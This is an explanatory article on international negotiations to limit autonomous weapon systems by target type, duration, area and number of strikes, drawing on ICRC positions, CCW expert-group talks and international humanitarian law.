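# Limits on target types, duration and geographic area in autonomous weapons diplomacy

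## What an autonomous weapon is told before it is activated

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such guns since the early 1980s, and armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. Since about 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in war and promotes the laws of war, has pressed states to restrict autonomous weapons further, and groups of states have made similar proposals. The proposals would limit the types of target such a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and how many times it may strike. Diplomats negotiate these operating limits mainly in Geneva, in an expert group under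 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### A weapon that searches for radars

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a loitering munition designed to destroy enemy air-defence radars. It is an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it detects a target, and dives into it. According to IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025), the design has more than 40 years of operational experience and works on the principle of "fire and forget". The brochure adds that crews can launch it from canisters on land or at sea "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

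*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), describes the sequence. Before launch, the operator programs a loitering area. The aircraft flies there, orbits, and searches for radar emissions, which can last about two and a half hours. It compares the signature of each emission with a stored library of known hostile air-defence systems. If the match is good enough, it dives onto the emitter without anyone confirming the target. If the radar shuts down before impact, the aircraft automatically aborts the attack.

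Before a Harpy is launched, people have compiled its library of radar emissions, judged that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and set how certain a match must be. They have also chosen the area, and the aircraft's endurance sets the latest time a strike can happen. But the operator does not know which radar the Harpy will strike, if any, when it will strike, or what will be next to the radar at the time. A mobile radar might be in an empty field at launch and beside a block of flats an hour later. Its emissions are the same in both places, so comparing them with the library does not reveal the flats.

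According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular person or object that triggers a strike, and probably cannot know in advance what that will be, exactly when and where the strike will land, or whom it will harm.

### The terms, military and legal

The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, a sensor reading triggers the use of force. This includes certain loitering munitions, the close-in guns that protect ships, and mines, although the expert group leaves mines to a separate CCW protocol. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain artificial intelligence. A weapon that only navigates autonomously does not qualify, and neither does software that recommends targets to an officer, since a person still decides whether to fire.

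The weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that makes it treat something as a target. The Harpy's profile is a radar signature, while another weapon's might be the shape, heat, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A profile describes a type, so anything that produces matching readings will fit it. Some profiles are more closely tied to their targets than others. Sari notes that the Harpy detects the emission that defines its category of target, whereas a weapon that recognises vehicles from camera images relies on learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. Sari illustrates the general difficulty with a rocket launcher and a lorry. Even when rocket launchers are known to be lawful targets, the weapon must still determine which of the two its sensor has detected.

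An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target. A Harpy can carry out only one, because it destroys itself in the attack. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft, can carry out many after a single activation. Once activated, it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target without operator input.

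Most of the targeting rules in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down an enemy missile with a ship's gun is therefore an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that strikes six times after one activation has made one attack or six.

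Under the same treaty, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Objects that are military by nature keep that character wherever they go. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only by use, and it stops being one when it returns to exclusively civilian service.

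Every attack must then satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and wounded or surrendering soldiers gain it.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
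- Precautions oblige those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty is one of effort and does not guarantee a result.

For someone launching a Harpy, distinction depends largely on the accuracy of the target library, because a hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by nature. Proportionality is harder to assess. Sari argues that nobody can judge the expected harm or the expected advantage without knowing the location and immediate surroundings of the actual target. At launch, the operator knows the boundaries of the search area but little else about where the warhead will detonate.

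### Three ways of giving permission

How much a commander knows about a target depends on the form that permission to attack takes. For example, a commander could give three different orders against the same enemy with the same radars, and would know a different amount about the target under each.

In the simplest case, the commander approves each target. Reconnaissance finds a radar on a ridge. The commander sees a farmhouse 300 metres away in recent imagery, judges that the blast will not reach it, and orders one missile fired at that radar. The missile may home on the radar's emissions to improve its aim, as the American HARM missile does, but Sari points out that such a weapon does not select its target, because a person chose it before launch. If reconnaissance finds a second radar, the commander has to make a second decision.

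Listing targets in a batch speeds this up. Suppose the staff have located nine radars and prepared a file on each. The commander reads the files and signs one order for all nine. NATO plans many of its strikes in roughly this way. In Sari's account of the alliance's doctrine, staff nominate candidates, gather intelligence on each one, test the quality of that intelligence, and then validate the candidate as a lawful military objective. After further steps, including a proportionality assessment, the approved targets go onto a Joint Prioritized Target List. The joint force commander's approval turns that list into a single order to engage every target on it, each of which has already been examined individually.

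Target lists go out of date because validation may come days or weeks before the strike, and Sari cites military manuals that deal with this problem. The British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the attacker must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved list. NATO doctrine adds a last check, positive identification, in which the unit about to fire confirms that it has the validated target in front of it.

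Under a class authorization the commander describes a kind of target and leaves the weapon to find the individual ones. An order of this type might permit strikes on any radar that matches the library, inside a box of 20 by 30 kilometres, for the next two hours, up to a maximum of six. Launching six Harpys would be one way to carry it out. The commander has examined no particular radar. There may be two in the box, or eleven, or none. Like the listed batch, this is a batch authorization, meaning one human decision that permits several engagements, but here nobody could write down the targets at the moment of signing. (A single Harpy, which can strike only once, leaves its operator equally ignorant of the target, on a smaller scale.)

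The hardware does not always determine which form of permission the operator gives. Sari's second example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that can recognise types of target from camera images. In standard use the operator assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael has left it to the user's policy and rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another, and has described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible later addition. If the bomb may attack another target, the operator has moved some way from authorising a list of particular targets towards authorising a class of them.

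Diplomats in Geneva have drawn much the same distinction. On 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record, the expert group's chair explained an exception in the group's description of autonomous weapons. The exception covers cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not cover a category or class within which the system itself determines what to engage. The description would therefore include a weapon acting on a class authorization but not one working through a listed batch. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because an officer can identify a column of forty vehicles as a formation without having looked at each vehicle. The column would be a "specific group" in the chair's sense but only loosely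 a list.

This is why the diplomatic limits mainly concern class authorizations. A list already fixes what the weapon may strike, where, and how many times, so operating limits add little beyond an expiry date for the intelligence. In a class authorization, the limits provide nearly all the constraint. Without the box and the two-hour limit, the order above would permit a strike on any matching radar that the aircraft could reach before its fuel ran out.

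### Where states negotiate the limits

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework treaty and five protocols on particular weapons, including mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN member states, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch put the number of parties at 128 and stressed that they include all the major military powers. That is unusual; the United States, Russia and China, for instance, have not joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions.

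The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, after three years of informal meetings, to discuss what UN documents call "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The group is open to every party, and diplomats do much of the talking. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. In den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and drafted a "rolling text" of possible elements, which he revised during the talks. The version he described in 2025 contained limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale. His examples included self-destruct mechanisms, a cap on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, and a safeguard against the system changing its own mission parameters without human judgement.

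The group decides by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if no party objects. A single delegation can therefore block wording that a hundred others support. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives two examples from 2021. In April the group finished its 2020 session without a substantive report, and later that year it could not agree on how to reflect its own deliberations. Consensus also encourages vague wording, because delegations can accept the same sentence while reading it differently. When the group adopted a full report in September 2026, its chair told the parties that it reflected no single delegation's preferred outcome, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

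An agreed report goes to a meeting of the parties, in this case the Review Conference of November 2026, but is not legally binding. Binding rules would require a mandate to negotiate, an agreed protocol, and then each state's consent to be bound.

The ICRC takes part as an observer, as do states outside the convention, international organisations, campaign groups and academics. It can speak, circulate papers and propose wording, but it cannot block a text or add to one without the parties' agreement. In August 2026, for example, it asked them to restore a provision from earlier versions of the rolling text that restricted these weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC has more influence than its formal position suggests. As Sari shows, it began the practice of defining autonomous weapons by their "critical functions", the selection and engagement of targets. The expert group then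 adopted that practice.

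## The Red Cross argument for operating limits

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and since 2015 it has asked states to agree on limits. For several years it left open whether those limits should be law, policy standards or shared practice. Meanwhile, many states took up the phrase "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) broke the phrase into elements such as predictable technology, accurate information about the context of use and the potential for timely intervention, but conceded that these did not settle how much control was enough. A limit on hours or square kilometres is more definite, because a commander can write it into an order and an investigator can later check whether the weapon stayed within it.

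### Three kinds of control

The proposal took shape in a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts worked through fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the target profile, the sensors, the loitering time, the communication links and the presence of civilians, and considered what control people would need in each case. No single combination of measures suited every case, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues reported in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). They sorted the measures into three kinds:

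- Controls over the weapon's parameters restrict what it may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and what its munitions can do. They include fail-safe mechanisms, such as self-destruction if the weapon leaves its permitted area.
- Controls over the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon, for example with exclusion zones, fences and warnings.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person watch the weapon, veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

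Operating limits are controls over a weapon's parameters. Boulanin and colleagues doubted that these controls would be enough on their own, because most battlefields change quickly, and expected most attacks to need all three kinds of control. Whatever the combination, the user had to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place of use and exercise judgement and intent over the use of force.

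In its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in May, the ICRC (2021) asked for legally binding rules. It recommended prohibiting "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed a combination of restrictions:

- limits on types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature
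- limits on duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- limits on situations of use, such as allowing only places without civilians
- requirements for effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

This structure, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. An advocacy paper by the ICRC (2026) describes it as widely supported. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed that the organisation was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

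The 2020 report offered a method for choosing controls case by case. In its 2021 position, the ICRC asked states to write some of these controls into law, though it proposed no figures for hours, kilometres or strikes. The ICRC said these limits mostly matched what armed forces already did. Most autonomous weapons operated autonomously only for short periods, many were fixed in place, and human operators supervised almost all of them in real time. The ICRC did not expect this restraint to last. Many remotely controlled weapons could already identify or track targets, so a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would let them fire on their own.

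### The argument from foreseeability

The ICRC restated its reasoning in December 2025, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper takes distinction, proportionality and precautions in turn and finds the same difficulty in each. Its general argument has four steps:

1. IHL requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. People can judge only the effects that they can foresee.
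3. Foresight fails as the range of possible targets, times and places grows.
4. People must therefore limit that range before they activate the weapon.

The ICRC holds that users must ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes" across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. In the earlier example, an order permits strikes on enemy radars in a box of 20 by 30 kilometres for two hours. The commander has to be satisfied that a strike would be lawful wherever a radar might be in those 600 square kilometres, at any time in the two hours. Suppose the box includes a crowded clinic, and a strike on a mobile radar parked beside it would cause excessive civilian harm. Even if a radar is unlikely to be there, the commander must account for that strike if it is reasonably foreseeable. The commander could exclude the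 area around the clinic or end the mission before the clinic opens. The legal test therefore produces the limits, because the commander has to narrow the order until every strike it still allows would be lawful.

Ten states made a similar argument in a 2021 paper to the expert group, saying that operators need "spatial and temporal constraints", along with predictable and explainable weapons, to exercise meaningful control. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a study from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, quotes the paper.

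### What the law requires of people

The claim that people must make the legal judgements has good support in the treaty text. Additional Protocol I addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds that states and armed groups are abstract entities and can apply the law only through human beings. Some of the judgements are also hard to calculate. Boulanin and colleagues point out that no fixed formula relates civilian deaths to military advantage. Software could count the people around a target without determining whether killing them would be excessive.

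One objection is that IHL regulates results and does not specify any form of control. It forbids attacks on civilians and excessive incidental harm, so on this view an attacker who avoids both has complied, whatever the mix of people and software. Some experts at the workshop held a related position, which Boulanin and colleagues call "technology-orientated". Its supporters think that designers could one day overcome the difficulties autonomous weapons pose for IHL, and that users would need less control during an attack as the weapons became more sophisticated. Limits on time and area would then address the shortcomings of current machines, and armed forces could relax the limits as the machines improved.

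The objection does not account for how much of this law concerns decisions. Proportionality, for instance, depends on what the attacker expected. An attack may still be lawful if it kills a family whose presence nobody could have discovered, while one that was expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if, by luck, nobody is hurt. Somebody therefore has to form an expectation before the attack, even if the result turns out to be good.

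The ICRC's requirement of human judgement leaves open how detailed that judgement must be. A commander who studies a target profile, a map and a time limit before signing an order has also made a judgement. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out certain technical tasks, as long as people determine whether the machines do them well enough for the attack to comply with the law. Its position does not by itself forbid the use of software to recognise a radar, although it does rule out leaving the proportionality decision to software.

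The ICRC argues that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants. It acknowledges, however, that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and it wants a treaty partly to settle that disagreement. A cap on the number of strikes or a time limit would not be a new kind of rule, because weapons treaties have often regulated design as well as results. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.

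### Precision and foresight

Commanders have never been able to foresee everything. An artillery officer who orders twenty shells fired into a wood does not know exactly where each will land or who is under the trees. The Harpy, by contrast, is an autonomous weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Some proponents argue that autonomous weapons could be more precise than other weapons and could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) better than humans do.

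The ICRC answered in 2021 that autonomy weakens precision, because the user decides in more general terms and knows less about what the weapon will strike, when and where. It also rejected the comparison between humans and machines. In its view, the right comparison is between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they have chosen and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. Armed forces can use new technology to improve precision without letting the weapon choose the target.

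The two sides use "precision" in different senses. Proponents can point to how accurately a weapon hits what its sensor has detected, while the ICRC is concerned with how much the user knew about that object beforehand. The artillery officer's shells may scatter widely, but the officer knows where the wood is and that the shells will land within a minute or so. The Harpy is accurate, but its operator knows much less about where it will explode.

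The ICRC's choice of comparison is sound, because an armed force deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon usually has other weapons available. Its conclusion that autonomy worsens "whatever challenges" commanders already face in anticipating an attack's effects is harder to accept in full, because it supplies no casualty data and counterexamples are easy to construct. For example, someone who sends an autonomous weapon to hunt warships in an empty stretch of ocean may not know which warship it will hit, but can be almost certain that no civilian ship is nearby. That is much more certainty about civilians than someone has when shelling a town, even at known coordinates.

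The commander therefore needs to foresee whether every possible strike would be lawful, but not which one will happen. The test in the December 2025 paper can be read this way. The operator of a radar-hunting weapon does not have to predict which radar it will find, as long as striking any radar within reach would be lawful. On that reading, artillery does not refute the argument, because an artillery officer must also be able to assess the consequences of shells landing anywhere in their expected spread.

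The ICRC also answers claims of better performance by citing the duty to take precautions. It says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely controlled drone could do the same job and let its operator call off the strike when civilians appeared, the law might require the attacker to use the drone. By the same reasoning, the autonomous weapon would be the better choice if the attacker had good grounds to expect it to cause less civilian harm.

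### How range affects risk

The ICRC's 2021 background paper lists factors that increase the risk of circumstances changing between activation and strike, including targets whose legal status changes quickly, longer operations, larger areas, more strikes, and more crowded or complex surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues explain that even a weapon that follows fixed rules ("if x happens, do y") can have consequences that are hard to predict, because they depend on what is around the target at the time.

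The more strikes a weapon carries out, the more likely it is that at least one will be a mistake. Suppose each strike has a 2% chance of hitting something that the user would have ruled out after seeing it. If the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 11% over six strikes and 33% over twenty. A commander who must answer for all possible strikes will therefore find it harder to be confident about the larger mission.

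The size of the area and the duration of an operation are poor measures of risk on their own. The ICRC says users can manage the risks more easily on the high seas, for example, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas. A weapon might search hundreds of square kilometres there without coming near a civilian, while ten minutes could be too long in a busy street. Boulanin and colleagues also conclude that the permissible duration and area depend on the weapon and the location. The argument therefore supports limits fitted to each operation, but does not show that any particular number of hours or kilometres is safe everywhere.

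Some weapons would remain unpredictable even under tighter limits. If machine learning allows a weapon to change what it attacks after activation, the user may be unable to predict its behaviour even in a small area. The ICRC would therefore prohibit such weapons. In its December 2025 paper, it makes a similar argument about some complex swarms, because people can predict their behaviour only as a probability distribution. That reason is too broad as stated, since artillery shells also scatter according to a probability distribution. The important difference is whether testing has established the distribution and whether it is narrow enough for a commander to judge the attack.

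Another objection is that limiting a weapon's range does not make its software more reliable. A weapon that confuses lorries with rocket launchers will do so as readily in a small area as in a large one. The ICRC treats reliability as a separate requirement. Reliability depends on the target profile, the sensors, the software and the accuracy of the strike. If users cannot understand or predict what a weapon will do, the ICRC considers its use "tantamount to blind firing", and existing law already prohibits it.

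Limits reduce opportunities for error. If the software mistakes one lorry in 200 for a rocket launcher, a weapon that encounters 1,000 lorries will make about five such mistakes, while one that encounters 40 per mission will make about one every five missions. But a smaller area does not always improve the ratio of correct strikes to mistakes. If the area contains 40 lorries and no launchers, every strike will be a mistake. Reducing the area helps most when the commander knows what is inside it, which is usually easier to establish when the area is small. Limits can also make tests more informative. Boulanin and colleagues note that engineers cannot foresee how a system will behave in every situation, so an order that permits fewer situations is easier to compare with what the testers have tried.

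### Supervision as well as limits

The Red Cross wants the limits set before activation because that may be the last time a person makes a decision about the attack. Both the 2020 report and the December 2025 paper hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues reason that from then on, anything in the weapon's area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not detected it yet. But many autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can stop them, and if that person can veto an unlawful strike, such tight advance limits might seem unnecessary.

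The ICRC answers that limits and supervision serve different legal duties. Before an attack, those responsible must assess whether it will comply with the law, and limits make that assessment possible. During the attack, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and supervision makes it possible to do so. A supervisor's veto cannot make up for the lack of a proper assessment at launch. If a bus pulls up beside a targeted radar after twenty minutes, a two-hour limit will not stop the strike. In the ICRC's view, instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own.

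People are also unreliable supervisors of automated systems. Their attention wanders when a machine appears to be working well, and they may trust it too much. They may also trust it too little and ignore useful information. Boulanin and colleagues say this is why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Operators who suddenly have to take control may also be unable to understand the situation quickly enough. Boulanin and colleagues attribute two incidents in Iraq in 2003 to this problem, both involving American Patriot air-defence systems that hit friendly forces. The commander in charge of the Patriots described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

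More supervisors can help, but they are expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of humans, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. Six vehicles with one payload each would need thirteen people, which would remove much of the personnel saving that makes swarms attractive.

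In war, the enemy may also jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor, and an incoming missile may leave the supervisor no time for a veto. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that stricter limits on the weapon and its environment must then compensate for weaker supervision. Limits also make supervision easier where it is possible, since a person can watch a small area for a short time more attentively than a large one for many hours.

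The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues accepted that weapons aimed at objects might operate without supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls gave the user enough certainty that protected people and objects were not at risk. The ICRC's 2021 position called for effective supervision without mentioning exceptions. Its December 2025 paper asks for supervision and the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and requires an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where they are not feasible. The paper does not qualify the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements in this way, so they would apply even to a supervised weapon.

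Much then depends on how states interpret "feasible". Nobody can supervise a munition after launch if it has no data link, but its designers might have been able to include one. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an armed force from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed, so it would probably ask what was feasible when the force chose the weapon. A state that considered only what was feasible after launch could buy munitions without data links and rely on their self-destruct mechanisms to satisfy the rule.

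## Limits on types of target

Diplomats who talk about limiting types of target can mean any of three rules. A ban on targeting people would forbid autonomous weapons from attacking human beings directly. A by-nature rule would let them attack only objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and warships. Under a mission list, the commander would name the permitted types of target for each mission, and the weapon could attack nothing else.

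An order can satisfy one of these rules and break another. An order to attack "lorries carrying ammunition" names a type and does not target people, but it breaks the by-nature rule because an ordinary lorry is a military objective only because of its load. An order to attack "soldiers in enemy uniform" also names a type, but it breaks the ban on targeting people. It might still satisfy the by-nature rule. Additional Protocol I applies the test of nature, location, purpose and use only "in so far as objects are concerned", so a state could argue that a soldier is as military by nature as a tank.

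Of the proposed rules, the limit on types of target has gone furthest in the negotiations. According to Digital Watch, the expert group's 2023 report already called on states to limit the types of target that these weapons can engage, but did not confine them to objects that are military by nature. In August 2026 the ICRC asked the group to add the other two rules to its draft. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the Review Conference in November agreed only to work on an instrument with no clear content or settled legal status, so it is unclear whether those two rules will be adopted.

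### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC's clause would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people in some other way. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at the chair's consultation in January 2026 also wanted an explicit ban.

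Much of the wording of the ICRC's clause comes from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but the clause is broader. The treaty defines such a mine by what it is designed to do, while the clause applies to weapons "designed or used" to target people. It would therefore also bar an army from loading a profile of the human body into a weapon built to find vehicles.

The ICRC's main reason for opposing the use of autonomous weapons against people is that a person's legal status can change within seconds, often without any sign that a sensor could reliably detect. Soldiers who surrender become protected at once, but the law prescribes no single way of surrendering. States disagree even about the white flag. The ICRC's December 2025 paper notes that France and Belgium are among the states that regard it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request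 to negotiate. The paper adds that a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder the rifle and fire.

Wounded soldiers may give no signal. An unconscious soldier lies still, as a sniper does. Someone in great pain may gesture incoherently, or move towards the enemy's lines to find a doctor. The law protects these people, but they still fit a target profile based on the human body.

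It is often hard to tell whether a civilian may be attacked because the answer depends on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell the weapons remains protected, but one who commits the same theft to help the other side is taking a direct part in the fighting and may be attacked for as long as the theft lasts. The campaign group Article 36 points out in *Targeting people* (2019) that detecting a firearm is not enough to settle the question, even together with someone's clothing, gestures, height and location. It cites as a warning the "signature strikes" in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men who showed characteristics associated with terrorism. People were still making the decisions in those strikes, yet critics objected that the characteristics did not match the legal definition of a fighter.

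The ICRC also invokes the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. Suppose twenty loitering munitions search a valley for human shapes. The first few strikes wound some soldiers, and the remaining munitions keep searching. They will find the wounded, who still match the target profile. One such strike might be an accident, but the ICRC argues that a commander who sends a swarm that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers should expect many, and that the attack may amount to denying quarter.

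Two further reasons concern the use of these weapons outside war. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so they cannot shoot people merely for belonging to a category. A gun on a border fence is likely to face smugglers and migrants more often than soldiers. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* argues more broadly that IHL would never be the only body of law governing autonomous weapons, and often not the main one. The ICRC also worries about proliferation, because it expects that armed groups, criminals and abusive governments could acquire or modify such weapons once armies have them.

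The most practical reply from defenders of these weapons concerns base defence. A garrison could fence off a strip of ground, put up warnings and let a sentry gun fire at anyone who entered. No civilian would have reason to be there. The campaign group Article 36 accepts in *Target profiles* (2019) that existing law might permit a weapon that targets people if its users effectively kept civilians out for as long as it was active. But it objects that a fence would not protect a soldier who was wounded after entering the strip. It also fears that closed zones reverse the burden of proof. A shepherd who strayed past the fence would have to show that he was harmless, whereas the law requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian.

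Bases also need autonomy less against people than against missiles. An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew a few seconds, but a person needs about a minute to run 300 metres, which is usually long enough for a guard to look at a screen and decide whether to fire. The argument for an autonomous sentry gun therefore depends on attacks that are too large for the guards to handle or that cut the link between the guards and the gun.

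A ban on targeting people would not protect enemy soldiers in tanks, aircraft or ships, because the vehicle would trigger the strike. A 2019 German army position paper, which Article 36 cites, made a similar distinction. It raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people, and excluded those intended mainly for use against objects such as projectiles, aircraft, tanks and ships.

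The reply about fighters in the open is harder to answer, because an army is allowed to shell an enemy company crossing an empty desert even though artillery shells cannot detect surrender either. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues more generally that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy them. A defender of these weapons could add that the duty to distinguish falls on the users, who can meet it by choosing a place where everyone is an enemy soldier.

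The comparison with artillery is fair for the first strike, but less so for later ones. An officer chooses where to aim the shells and can cease fire if the survivors raise their hands. A loitering weapon seeks out people, including those who have stopped fighting since its launch. Better software might narrow the difference. Software that recognised raised hands would save some lives, so Article 36 is too quick to dismiss such hopes as "imaginary techno-fixes". But it would not save soldiers who cannot raise their hands, and it could not establish why a civilian was stealing a rifle.

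The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It does not claim that every such attack would be unlawful, and it acknowledges that some of its proposals go beyond existing law. The ban would therefore rule out some attacks that are now lawful, perhaps including the one in the desert, in order to prevent others. Most states have already accepted a similar trade-off for anti-personnel mines, giving up even minefields they could have fenced and marked, while keeping their anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC says that armed forces now use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed anti-personnel versions.

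### Objects that are military by nature

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I gives four grounds on which an object can contribute to military action. The examples are the ICRC's:

- nature, when the object is military in itself, like a tank, a fighter jet or a military radar
- location, when the object matters because of where it is, like a hill
- purpose, when the enemy intends to use the object, like a bridge that its troops are about to cross
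- use, when the enemy is using the object now, like a hotel where soldiers are staying.

One ground is enough, provided the attack also offers a definite military advantage. An ICRC study concluded that the whole definition is customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol, and that it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location*, written from a Danish perspective, finds no convincing argument to the contrary.

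In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a clause restricting the use of autonomous weapons "to military objectives by nature", a limit that had appeared in earlier drafts. A tank remains military whoever drives it and wherever it goes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. Suppose soldiers board the bus at six in the morning, just as a commander authorises an autonomous weapon to attack troop transports. They get off at half past six, and the driver returns to the normal route. At seven the weapon detects the bus, now full of commuters. The bus is a civilian object again, but its shape, engine heat and speed are the same as before.

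The December 2025 paper gives further reasons for the rule. To establish that an object is a military objective by purpose, attackers must work out what the enemy intends to do with it, and the clues vary too much to fit into a profile. The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume civilian use of objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and buses. Military equipment is also easier to recognise. A profile based on the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, but a profile of utility trucks taken over by soldiers will readily fit similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting.

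Objects that are military by nature have a more stable status than those that are military by location, purpose or use, but striking them may still be unlawful. A tank in a museum has a gun and tracks, but destroying it would normally bring no military advantage. The ICRC warns against classifying objects as military objectives wholesale or in advance, and exempts objects that are military by nature from this warning only "to some extent". An object's nature also does not show which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, so a weapon that recognised T-72s would need some other way to tell the two armies apart.

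The rule would also bar autonomous weapons from attacking many lawful targets, including the bridge, the hotel and the ammunition lorry. An army could still attack them with a weapon aimed at a target a person had chosen. The military disadvantage would be greatest where nobody can find the lorry in advance and jamming prevents anyone from controlling a weapon that searches for it.

### From a legal category to a sensor reading

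A weapon's sensors measure shape, heat, sound or radio emissions, not legal status, so people have to translate a legal category into a target profile before the weapon can act on it. For example, a lawyer may conclude that enemy armoured vehicles are lawful targets. Engineers then choose measurable features of those vehicles, such as their outline or engine heat, and software compares sensor readings with those features.

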